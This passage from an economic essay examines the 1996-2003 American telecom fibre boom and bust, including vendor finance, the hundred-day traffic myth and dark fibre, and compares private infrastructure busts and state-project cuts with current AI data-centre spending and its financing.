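The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made established local telephone companies connect with rivals and rent them parts of their networks, and many companies started up to take advantage. But the act doesn't explain very well why companies laid so much fibre between cities, because long-distance service had been open to competition since the break-up of AT&T in 1984. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that companies specialising in long-distance fibre raised their spending more than any other part of the industry, and later cut it more.

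Four companies had nationwide American fibre networks in 1990, and ten had them in 2000. The country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 to 320,000 miles between 1996 and 2000. This was partly because each company wanted a national network, since one network linking twenty cities is worth more than two linking ten each. Each also hoped to finish before its rivals and take their customers. By the end of the boom, twenty long-distance fibre companies served Minneapolis, compared with about five in 1990.

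Telecom companies in Washington dug up the streets to lay duplicate fibre. A consultant there told Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company was "laying fiber next to what was put there last month". The mayor eventually suspended the digging to keep traffic moving.

The table gives yearly investment by American telephone, mobile and cable companies, without adjusting for inflation. The figures come from *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018* (Brogan, 2019), a research brief for the trade association USTelecom.

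| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | – | 0.7% |
| 1997 | 65.0 | +18% | 0.8% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | +10% | 0.8% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | +28% | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | +29% | 1.2% |
| 2001 | 111.5 | −6% | 1.1% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | −35% | 0.7% |
| 2003 | 57.0 | −21% | 0.5% |

The eight-year average is 0.8 percent of GDP, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's March estimate rather than his September one. Doms's figures for publicly traded companies peak at nearly the same level, $121 billion, but fall earlier, dropping 25 percent in 2001. Census Bureau figures drop only 7 percent that year, close to the drop in Brogan's.

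Much of the money came from lenders. Between 1999 and 2001 American telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion, about as much as the table shows they invested. Some of the borrowing went towards acquisitions and radio licences, so debt didn't fund all of the investment. Even so, borrowing on this scale left the industry vulnerable if lenders became less willing to lend.

### Lending to the customer

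Start-ups that could not borrow enough from banks could often borrow from their equipment suppliers to buy the suppliers' products, an arrangement called vendor finance. The supplier makes a sale immediately but gets its cash only if the customer survives. Chip suppliers that invest in their own customers take a similar risk.

Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had committed $7.2 billion in financing to its customers by March 2000, according to the magazine CFO. That was about 19 percent of its sales in the previous financial year. Its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of 2000. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* describes industrial companies, rather than banks, as among the most reckless lenders of the boom.

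The suppliers' losses show how little the equipment was worth once its owner had failed. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to the start-up NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that the highest bid for NETtel's assets two months later was $21.4 million. Winstar owed Lucent $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001. According to Treasury & Risk (2001), Winstar then sued Lucent for $10 billion, arguing that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by not lending all it had promised.

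Vendor finance can work. McCarthy points out in *Vendor Financing Gets a New Lease* that IBM has long lent to its customers respectably, and that such loans arguably helped build some successful telecom networks. Telecom suppliers, however, made large loans to a few customers who were all betting on the same forecast. These customers tended to fail together, so a supplier lost its loans and its future sales at the same time.

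### The hundred-day myth

The forecast relied on the boom's best-known statistic, that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. At that rate, traffic would have multiplied by about 12.5 each year, but it actually about doubled.

Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that an industry association traced the claim to a press release of February 1997 and a US Department of Commerce report of April 1998. The press release came from WorldCom, a long-distance company that owned the internet carrier UUNet. The claim had been roughly true during 1995 and 1996, when the web was new and traffic on the internet's main long-distance links grew about a hundredfold. Traffic then went back to roughly doubling each year.

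Odlyzko, the historian of the British railway mania, was then working at AT&T's research laboratories. In 1998 he and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, published evidence of the slower growth. His *Internet growth* also showed that anyone could have tested the popular claim with simple arithmetic. At the end of 1994 the American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had then doubled every three months, it would have grown 16-fold each year, and nearly 17-million-fold by the end of 2000. Divided among 500 million users, that traffic would have come to about 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

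Even so, James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply could not keep up.

Odlyzko (2010) later pointed out that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the growth of their own network's capacity, which other people repeated as the growth rate of all internet traffic. Even the claim about capacity was too high. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) describes a talk in May 2000 in which UUNet's chief scientist spoke of tenfold growth every year while his slides showed sevenfold growth.

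Many engineers at the large carriers knew by the late 1990s that the story was false. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) summarises the reasons they gave him for keeping quiet. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The myth was also useful, because nobody examined expansion plans closely if the internet was exploding. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko told the managers of AT&T's own internet service that total traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so it was gaining market share, but many of the managers seemed disappointed because a story about falling behind had been a good way to get money out of head office.

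*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Richmond Fed study by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), gives a more forgiving account. It argues that new technology and new regulation made forecasts of the industry highly uncertain, and that the boom and bust make sense only in that context. This is a fair defence of investors who had to guess the demand for data ten years ahead, but a less convincing excuse for the hundred-day claim, which was about current traffic. Carriers could measure traffic in 1999, and Coffman and Odlyzko had already published a much better estimate.

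### More signals through the same glass

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several colours of light down the same strand, each with its own signal, and separates them at the other end. Before 1996 a fibre carried only one such channel, according to Doms. Equipment in 1996 could put eight channels on a fibre, each carrying 2.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 20. By 2000 the best systems had 160 channels and carried 400 gigabits per second.

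Suppose a company has ten fibres between two cities in 1996. Each carries a single channel and is full, and together they carry 25 gigabits per second. If traffic doubles every year, it reaches 400 gigabits per second by 2000. With one channel per fibre, the company would need 160 fibres and would have to lay 150 more. With the best equipment of 2000, it needs only one fibre, and the other nine are spare even though traffic has grown 16-fold.

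Companies laid the extra cable anyway. Odlyzko estimates that they multiplied the miles of long-distance fibre by five between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that multiplexing multiplied what each fibre could carry by a hundred:

5 × 100 = 500 times the potential capacity

Demand for long-distance bandwidth grew only about fourfold, more slowly than internet traffic, because the internet used a tenth of that bandwidth in 1997. The rest went to telephone calls and to data lines that businesses leased for their own use, which grew more slowly. The table applies Odlyzko's growth rate for each use over four years.

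| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | – | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days, the same calculation would give a total about 2,500 times the 1997 level. Anyone who believed in that growth rate would therefore have expected a fibre shortage even after capacity had grown 500-fold.

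The factor of a hundred for multiplexing may be too high, since Doms's figures for the best equipment rise only 20-fold between 1996 and 2000. With a factor of 20, potential capacity still grew a hundredfold, 25 times as much as demand grew.

Optimists replied that cheap capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, the best-known telecom analyst on Wall Street, said so in 1998. Odlyzko tested the idea on the link between SWITCH, the Swiss university network, and the United States. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link, and traffic rose above its trend only briefly. Over almost five years capacity grew by 165 percent a year and traffic by a steady 88 percent. This is only one link, but the national figures show a similar pattern. Cheap capacity probably did encourage people to invent new uses for the internet, but new services took about a decade to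 spread through society, and the fibre companies had interest to pay in the meantime.

### How much of the fibre was in use

People often illustrate the glut by saying that 95 percent or more of the fibre was dark, meaning that no light was passing through it. The estimates that Laser Focus World collected around the end of 2002 support numbers like this, but they measure different things:

- About 10 percent of long-distance fibres carried any traffic, according to the research firm TeleGeography.
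- On those fibres, only about 10 percent of the available channels were in use. Potential capacity in use was therefore 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. On the routes into Chicago it was 1.3 percent.
- Actual traffic came to between 5 and 15 percent of the internet backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped, in the estimate of an analyst at the consulting firm RHK.

These percentages overstate the waste, because a well-run network would have had plenty of dark fibre even without a bubble. Fibre is cheap compared with the cost of digging a trench and getting permission to dig it, so a sensible company installs far more than it needs, sometimes more than 400 strands in one cable. It can add the expensive electronics later, a channel at a time. Carriers also keep spare fibres in case a line fails, and spare capacity for peaks in traffic.

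The number of companies is better evidence of overbuilding. About forty firms ran internet backbones in the United States. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that the capacity to carry all the country's backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year at that time's prices. Split evenly, that would give each firm about $50 million a year, less than the $60 million in annual interest on a billion-dollar debt at 6 percent.

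### Bankruptcy and resale

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Once they stopped lending, companies that had counted on new loans to finish their networks ran out of money.

Twenty fibre companies serving the same city had none of the protection that local monopolies gave electric utilities. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more data through it costs very little, so each company had a reason to accept almost any price that covered its running costs.

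Global Crossing, which had built a fibre network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. The old shareholders got nothing, and at the end of 2003 a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million.

WorldCom's bankruptcy filing in July 2002, with debts of about $41 billion, was then the largest in American history. The company had hidden its falling profits partly by recording running costs as capital spending, including about $3 billion in 2001. Most of its bondholders received new bonds and shares worth roughly 36 cents for each dollar they were owed. The fraud also makes the investment figures for 2001 less reliable. If Brogan's total includes WorldCom's false entries, actual spending fell by about 8 percent that year instead of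 6.

The satellite-telephone company Iridium did even worse. According to Caslon, investors put around $6 billion into its satellites, and new owners bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million.

As with the American railroads, bankruptcy wiped out debts and left the networks in place. A company that emerged without debt could charge less than rivals that were still paying interest, which pushed some of those rivals towards bankruptcy too. McLeodUSA, once worth more than $5 billion on the stock market, went bankrupt in 2002 and again in 2005. The Northern Pacific railroad had also gone bankrupt twice.

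### A mild recession

Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment fell about 17 percent during 2001. This spending had added about three-quarters of a percentage point to economic growth in each of the three previous years, but in 2001 it subtracted 0.4 points. Doms (2005), in *IT Investment*, argues that the fall helped lead the economy into recession. Keefe (2004) estimates that telecom companies and their suppliers shed about 400,000 jobs between December 2000 and December 2003.

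The recession was short and shallow. It lasted from March to November 2001, and GDP fell by less than half a percent. Unemployment kept rising until mid-2003, but it peaked at 6.3 percent.

Telecom investment was not large enough to do much more damage by itself. It fell from 1.2 to 0.5 percent of GDP over three years, which took about 0.2 percentage points a year off growth before any knock-on effects. The Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and households kept buying houses and cars. Most of the losses fell on shareholders, bondholders and suppliers. Unlike the depositors in Jay Cooke's bank, the bondholders could not start a run by demanding their money back.

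Economists disagree more about telecom's share of the fall than about its size. Doms estimates that telecom companies cut their technology spending by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the total decrease. Doms assumes that their capital spending fell by 20 percent that year. If it fell by 6 percent, which is Brogan's figure, telecom's share of the decrease would be only about a fifth. Doms's estimate that telecom accounted for nearly all of a smaller decline in 2002 is more reliable, because Brogan's figures also show a collapse that year. Jonathan McCarthy (2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also found that communications equipment contributed much more to the bust than its size would suggest. In general, he found, the industries that had invested most in the boom cut back most afterwards.

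Doms found little sign that companies outside telecom and the dot-coms had bought too much technology. Output per hour of work grew faster after 2000 than during the boom, which would be odd if most of the new equipment had been useless.

Early statistics also overstated the boom. In 2001, official figures showed that business investment had grown at an annual rate of 19.1 percent in the first quarter of 2000. The current figure is 14.4 percent, notes Chinn (2026) in *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust*, who warns that statisticians will revise today's numbers for the AI boom too.

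### How long the glut lasted

If 1 percent of potential capacity was in use in 2002 and traffic doubled every year, the fibre should have filled up in six or seven years. But engineers kept increasing what each fibre could carry, so the spare capacity kept growing. Under the Atlantic, companies were using 2.7 terabits per second of a possible 12.3. Traffic that doubled every year would have filled those cables in a little over two years, but nobody laid a new transatlantic cable between 2003 and 2015.

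Some of the older equipment was never worth using again. In 2002 operators switched off the first transatlantic fibre cable, which had opened in 1988, because a single channel on a new cable could carry about 18 times as much data.

The companies that benefited most from the fibre had not paid to lay it. By 2005 Google was looking for dark fibre to connect its data centres, and other internet companies later did the same. Level 3 survived the bust and in 2011 bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including debt. Level 3's network now belongs to Lumen, which in 2024 announced $5 billion of new contracts, largely to connect data centres for AI.

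Americans now use vastly more data than they did during the telecom boom, but telecom companies have never again invested as much as they did at its height. The industry's highest annual investment since 2001 was $102.4 billion in 2022, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). In 2025 it invested $92.6 billion, according to USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure*, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. Even without adjusting for inflation, both totals are below the $118.1 billion invested in 2000. American railroad companies, by contrast, laid most of their track after the crash of 1873.

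## Why private booms end in busts and state projects in cuts

A state project stops growing when its sponsor will not give it more money. NASA reached that point in 1966, when President Johnson turned down a funding request that would only have kept its share of GDP steady. Private spending can stop because builders no longer expect a new railway or data centre to earn back its cost, or because outsiders stop lending to them.

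A legislature can misjudge what a project will cost, but the money it approves doesn't depend on future customers. Private builders spend based on forecasts of revenue, so their spending can rise well above what revenue will later support.

### What an asset has to earn

The capital charge is the yearly income, after running costs, that an asset must earn to repay its cost with a required return over its useful life. If r is the required return and L is the life in years, then for each dollar spent:

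capital charge = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. At 10 percent, an asset that lasts 5 years must earn about 26 cents a year for every dollar it cost, while one that lasts 40 years must earn about 10 cents. Most of the 26 cents goes to recovering the original dollar before the asset wears out.

If an asset lasts practically forever, the charge is just r. The typical line of the British railway mania did not earn even that much, since it returned 2.2 percent a year when government bonds paid 3 percent.

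Interest rates matter much more for long-lived assets than for short-lived ones. Raising the required return from 5 to 10 percent increases the amount a 40-year asset must earn each year by three-quarters, but raises it by only a seventh for a 5-year asset. For owners of short-lived assets, the greater risk is that the assets become obsolete early. At a 10 percent return, a machine expected to last five years must earn 26 cents a year for each dollar invested, but 40 cents if it is obsolete after three.

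Most of a data centre's cost is in short-lived equipment. If the $5.6 billion of computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus lasts five years and everything else lasts forty, the campus must earn about $1.7 billion a year after running costs to recover its cost with a 10 percent return. The computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost but 85 percent of the required annual earnings.

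The table shows how asset life affects a spending ceiling. It gives the income, as a percentage of GDP, that an industry needs each year if it invests 3 percent of GDP annually, its investors require a 10 percent return, and GDP stays flat.

| Years since building began | If assets last 5 years | If assets last 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 12.3 |

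Short-lived assets limit how large a fast boom can get, because customers have to appear within a few years. After five years the industry needs more than two and a half times as much income as it would if it were building railways. But from then on, new spending only replaces what wears out, so an industry that has found its customers can keep investing 3 percent of GDP indefinitely. Railway builders cannot do that even if they succeed, because their track keeps accumulating and after a few decades would have to earn an implausibly large share of the economy's income.

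Income can also fall short when the technology works well. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, simulates several futures for AI in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In one, productivity stalls because demand is too low to justify building more capacity.

Lenders may stop funding a boom before builders want to stop building. Even if a company is hugely successful, its lenders get back only the loan and the interest, while shareholders keep the rest, so lenders have less reason to bet on huge success. In January the BIS (2026) noted that share prices in the AI boom had run far ahead of prices in debt markets.

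The capital charge applies only to decisions to build. Once an asset exists, its owner will usually run it as long as its revenue covers its running costs, which is why American trains kept running in 1873 while construction of new track collapsed.

### Why builders go too far

Rivals often build for the same customers. In a simple textbook model, several companies compete for a prize worth $100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Two companies would spend $25 each, five would spend $16 each, and ten would spend $9 each. Total spending rises from $50 to $80 to $90 while the prize stays the same. No company gains by cutting back alone, and British railway directors faced the same problem.

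New capacity also arrives late. A company decides to build when customers are queuing and prices are high. The shortage continues while it builds, which encourages rivals to start too, and their projects open at around the same time. Companies that see a glut coming may still finish what they have begun, as British railways did after 1845.

Debt then turns a shortfall into a default. Suppose a company buys a $100 machine that should last five years and earn $26.40 a year. It borrows $70 at 7 percent and repays the loan over those five years in equal yearly instalments of about $17.10. If the machine earns 35 percent less than planned, the repayments take all its income and shareholders get nothing. If it earns any less, the company cannot pay its lender out of that income. A 40-year asset financed in the same way could earn almost 49 percent less than planned before its income failed to cover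 the repayments, because the loan is repaid more slowly. A company that had used only its own money would also have made a bad investment, but no creditor could force it to sell the machine.

A state project usually has no domestic rival and no loans of its own to default on. Governments can race each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to the Moon, but losing that race did not force the Soviet Union to sell assets to repay lenders.

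### Were the builders wrong to try?

The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that share prices can soar and collapse even if no one has been foolish. Their argument starts from the fact that uncertainty about a company's growth can raise its value. Suppose a company earns $1 a year and everyone knows that its earnings will grow by 10 percent a year. In fifteen years it will earn $4.18. Now suppose its growth is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent. The average growth rate is still 10 percent, but expected earnings in fifteen years are $8.20, because growing at 20 percent would add far more to earnings than not growing would take away. If investors later learn that growth will be 10 percent after all, expected earnings fall by about half.

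Pástor and Veronesi add that the risk changes as a technology spreads. At first the technology affects a small part of the economy, so investors can offset the risk with other holdings and will accept a low return. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt it, they can no longer offset the risk, so they demand a higher return, and prices may fall even though the technology is succeeding. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use this model to support their view that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market.

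In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model the capital spending of the five largest American technology companies as a response to a possible but rare productivity boom. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with that spending. If they are right, a bust could follow from investments that were reasonable when the companies made them.

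In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch object that theories of this kind do not explain why bubbles are more likely when many inexperienced investors are buying. Their best illustration is the arc lamp, an early electric light that the inventor Charles Brush demonstrated in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed Brush's company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly traded, and no bubble formed. In London, traders settled their accounts only once a fortnight, so they could buy shares they could not afford. British electrical companies raised about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and then the shares of the main Brush company in Britain lost £600,000 of their value in three days.

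Both cities were buying the same technology, so uncertainty about how well it worked cannot explain the difference. Britain and Ohio differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the source of the money matters. A boom can happen without novice investors, though, since experienced merchants supplied much of the capital for the British railway mania.

The economist Carlota Perez is more interested in what follows the crash. As HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs Part 4* (2026) summarizes her theory, a technological revolution begins with an installation phase, when speculators pay for a lot of infrastructure, often until a spectacular crash. The technology then spreads through the rest of the economy in a deployment phase. American railroads fit this pattern well, since companies laid most of their track after the crash of 1873. Fibre does too, if one counts the internet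 companies that later used it.

The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that the pattern applies to AI. In Perez's account, revenue arrives too slowly for the builders, but Thompson points out that AI's record spending has come with a historic surge in revenue. He calls this a rare exception, though it may be less rare than he thinks. Electric utilities in the 1920s also had paying customers as they built. Their revenue kept them solvent in the Depression, but they still cut construction by five-sixths. Early revenue therefore does more to prevent bankruptcy than to prevent a fall in spending.

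*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the current boom as a contest in which companies compete for a few dominant positions and rush to commit money early to get a head start. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model puts AI investment at around 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases, the estimate rises to around three times that level. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to invest early makes a bust more likely. Only a strong gain in productivity can keep the boom going.

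The estimate doubles when one assumption about demand changes, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Randall Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, argues that spending more than investors can recover may not be wasteful. Economies tend to invest too little in innovation because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, and a mania may help make up for this even though individual investors lose money. *The Bubble Triangle*, a history of financial bubbles, lists railways, bicycles and fibre optics among the technologies that bubbles have helped finance. The BIS paper compares investment with the technology's returns to society, so Morck's point weakens its estimate only if the model undercounts those returns. Lenders can lose money in either case.

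### How often booms end in busts

The BIS annual report cites canals, railroads and the internet as booms that ended in falling investment and a recession, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). These cases are famous partly because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often booms do. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this kind of evidence to studying the diets of champion racehorses. Even if most of the winners ate oats, we can't tell whether oats helped them win without knowing what the losers ate.

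William Gildea looked at nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. This sample is the most relevant to AI because it covers many booms that required physical construction.

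Alina Sorescu and three colleagues got a similar-looking figure in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018). They examined the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 73 percent of cases they found a bubble, defined as a rapid rise in the share price followed by a decline. According to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), they identified bubbles with statistical tests, whereas much of the earlier work had judged price charts in hindsight.

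Gildea's percentage is a share of booms, while Sorescu's is a share of innovations, some of which may never have had a boom. Dividing Gildea's roughly 150 busts by all the technologies he studied would give less than 20 percent. That would be the better starting point for forecasting a technology that had not yet attracted much money. AI already has a buildout boom, so Gildea's three in four is the better starting point for it.

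Goldfarb and Kirsch began with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from research on long economic cycles, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They looked for large rises and falls in share prices, which they call boom and bust episodes. They counted an episode as a bubble only if many novices had joined the market and a popular story had encouraged them to invest.

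This is a stricter test than Sorescu's, so fewer episodes should count as bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, although it transformed the treatment of diabetic children, and several technologies that were likely to cause bubbles according to their theory never did. They conclude that only some major innovations cause bubbles. An innovation is more likely to cause one if nobody knows who will profit from it and investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.

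All these samples have selection problems, though not all of them bias the results in the same direction. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list includes only innovations that turned out to be important, so it leaves out failures that may have ruined their investors. But people may remember a period of heavy building as a boom only because it ended in a crash. Television shares rose sharply without a comparable fall, and Kirsch told Federal News Network that for him and Goldfarb "it's not a bubble if it doesn't pop". That definition is fine for studying bubbles, but anyone who counts booms the same way will find that every boom ends in a bust.

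Warren and Gildea's article does not state how far prices or investment had to fall to count as a bust, and the bust rate could depend heavily on that threshold. Shares in new industries are volatile, and any price falls after its peak by definition. Wang and Chen cite a study of industries in general, which found that sharp rises in share prices make a crash more likely but do not necessarily lower average returns afterwards. So a high bust rate does not mean that everyone who invests in a boom should expect to lose money.

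Early investors can also remain well ahead after a large fall from the peak. A share that rises from $10 to $50 and then falls by 58 percent is still worth $21. The Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares closed at 1,005 in August 1995, peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 in September 2002. Someone who held the index throughout was still up 18 percent before inflation, while someone who bought at the peak had lost 77 percent. Sorescu and her colleagues found that, on average, the innovating companies' shares beat the market from the start of a bubble to its end.

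Whether an infrastructure boom ended in a bust depends on the definition. Azeem Azhar, the founder of the newsletter that published Gildea's results, told Fortune (2025) that a boom can overshoot and still be a boom if the fundamentals eventually catch up. By that standard, the American railroads of the 1870s were probably a boom, even though a third of their bonds stopped paying interest. An estimate of a spending ceiling depends on whether investment fell, and share prices are an unreliable guide to that. British railway investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847 while railway shares were falling.

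### Cuts and busts compared

Five of the cases covered earlier have spending figures for both a high point and three years later. The railroad row uses miles of new track because they are easier to compare than spending.

| Case | High point | Fall over the next three years | Who bore most of the loss | When building passed its old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1966 | 32% | Later missions and their contractors | Never |
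| British railways | 1847 | 70% | Ordinary shareholders | Not by 1860 |
| American railroads | 1872 | 79% | Bondholders and shareholders | By 1882 |
| American electric utilities | 1930 | 83% | Investors in holding companies | 1948, after adjusting for costs |
| American telecom | 2000 | 52% | Shareholders, bondholders and suppliers | Not by 2025 |

Apollo's budget fell more slowly than spending in any of the private booms, even though NASA needed less money once it had built its rockets. A legislature that wants to save money can trim a project without ending it. But a state project can also stop faster than any boom, as the supercollider did when Congress cancelled it.

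Private spending tends to fall quickly because many investors learn the same bad news together. In the Maryland Today interview *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb said that a bubble bursts when some uncertainty is resolved and the story behind the bubble is no longer believable. For online shops this happened after Christmas 1999, when investors learned from the season's results that delivering goods was harder and more expensive than they had assumed.

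When a state project loses its budget, taxpayers have already paid for the work, and the cut mainly hurts its staff, contractors and the towns around it. Nobody defaults, so the damage rarely spreads. NASA's spending fell by less than 0.2 percent of GDP between 1966 and 1968. The damage from a private bust depends heavily on who lent the money. The crash of 1873 closed banks and, according to Tiarsmith, brought on a five-year depression, while the recession that accompanied the telecom bust lasted eight months.

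After a bankruptcy, a new owner usually buys the private assets at a lower price and can make money from customers whose payments would never have covered the original cost. State assets often have no buyer. The Manhattan Project's factories stayed in use because the government still wanted bombs, but there were few other uses for the 20 kilometres of tunnel dug in Texas for the Superconducting Super Collider.

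Short-lived equipment leaves less behind after a bust than track or fibre does. If an industry buys the same number of machines every year and each lasts five years, three years without purchases will leave it with two-fifths of its machines. Such equipment may also be hard to sell. *The AI investment race* warns that AI hardware is specialised, so companies forced to sell it in a bust would find the natural buyers in trouble too. Their losses would be larger if they had borrowed more.

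Whether spending recovers after a bust depends on how much demand is still unmet and how much capacity is left over. Settlers moving west still needed new railroads after 1873, while telecom companies had more fibre than they could use after their own bust. After the London lighting bubble, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the gas companies' support. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that the city stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York were already lit.

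Owners of long-lived assets can put off new spending during a slump, because railway track laid just before a crash will still be usable ten years later. Owners of equipment that lasts only five years must soon replace it or lose capacity. Spending may therefore recover sooner after a bust in short-lived equipment, if customers are still paying enough to cover the capital charge on the replacements.

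## Whether AI spending behaves like either class

Science projects and infrastructure booms differ mainly in who funds them and what those funders expect in return. Which is the better guide to AI spending therefore depends on who funds AI and whether any of the money comes from customers.

The argument for treating AI as big science goes like this:

1. A few sponsors pay for AI, mostly in the hope of a research breakthrough.
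2. AI's income does not cover its cost.
3. A project that does not pay its way lasts only while its sponsors prefer it to other uses of their money.
4. Earlier sponsors stopped at well under 1 percent of GDP, so AI's sponsors will stop at about that level too.

The argument for treating it as an infrastructure boom is different:

1. Several companies compete to build, and each fears falling behind more than it fears building too much.
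2. Customers pay enough to make further building look worthwhile.
3. When the builders run short of their own cash, outsiders supply more.
4. Competition and outside money carry building past what customers will support, so spending reaches several percent of GDP and then collapses.

AI spending has already passed 1 percent of GDP, so the science argument set the limit too low. A weaker version could still be right, in which technology companies have more money than Congress was willing to spend but lose patience as Congress did. That depends on whether AI earns back what they spend on it.

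### Who pays

Until recently the largest builders paid for nearly everything out of their own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the combined capex of the five hyperscalers will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in. Free cash flow is what remains of it after capex, so the group's free cash flow would be negative.

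The table covers four of the five. The quarterly results come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report, three with negative free cash flow"), and the spending plans from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. All sums are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Cloud growth over a year |
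|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | −33.5 | 46.0 | 39% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | −9.1 | 30.7 | 103% |
| Microsoft | 170 | +18.6 | 33.2 | 48% |
| Meta | 135–145 | −2.1 | – | – |

Together the four were about $26 billion short in a quarter when they spent more than $210 billion on capex, so their own businesses still paid for roughly seven-eighths of it. That share is approximate because the companies define capex differently and Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European fine. Even so, the four were far from depending on bonds as the Northern Pacific did.

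The shortfall will probably last. According to 王, the rating agency S&P Global expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

These companies resemble the sponsors of a science project in that a handful of boards decide most of the spending. Shareholders can object, as they did in October, when Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall since the company went public. They fell more than 12 percent although cloud revenue had doubled, partly because advertising sales were disappointing. Meta is the closest to a single sponsor. It has no large cloud business and pays for AI out of advertising, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes.

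So far none of the four has cut its plans because of doubts about AI. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion, but only because other firms were late delivering data-centre capacity.

Outsiders have been willing to lend to hyperscalers, which sold about ten times as many bonds in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* The companies' debts are still low compared with their earnings because they had borrowed little before the boom.

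Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related firms by the start of 2026. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that these loans carried interest rates 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark, compared with 6.1 points for loans to other firms, so lenders were treating AI-related firms as about as risky as other borrowers.

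Van Nieuwerburgh also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' new computing needs will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with outside capital funding more than half. This estimate and the seven-eighths figure can both be right, because a hyperscaler's capex leaves out the data centres it rents.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-documented example of such an arrangement. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the deal in detail:

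1. Meta started as the sole owner of the project, which will draw about 2 gigawatts. It sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept the rest.
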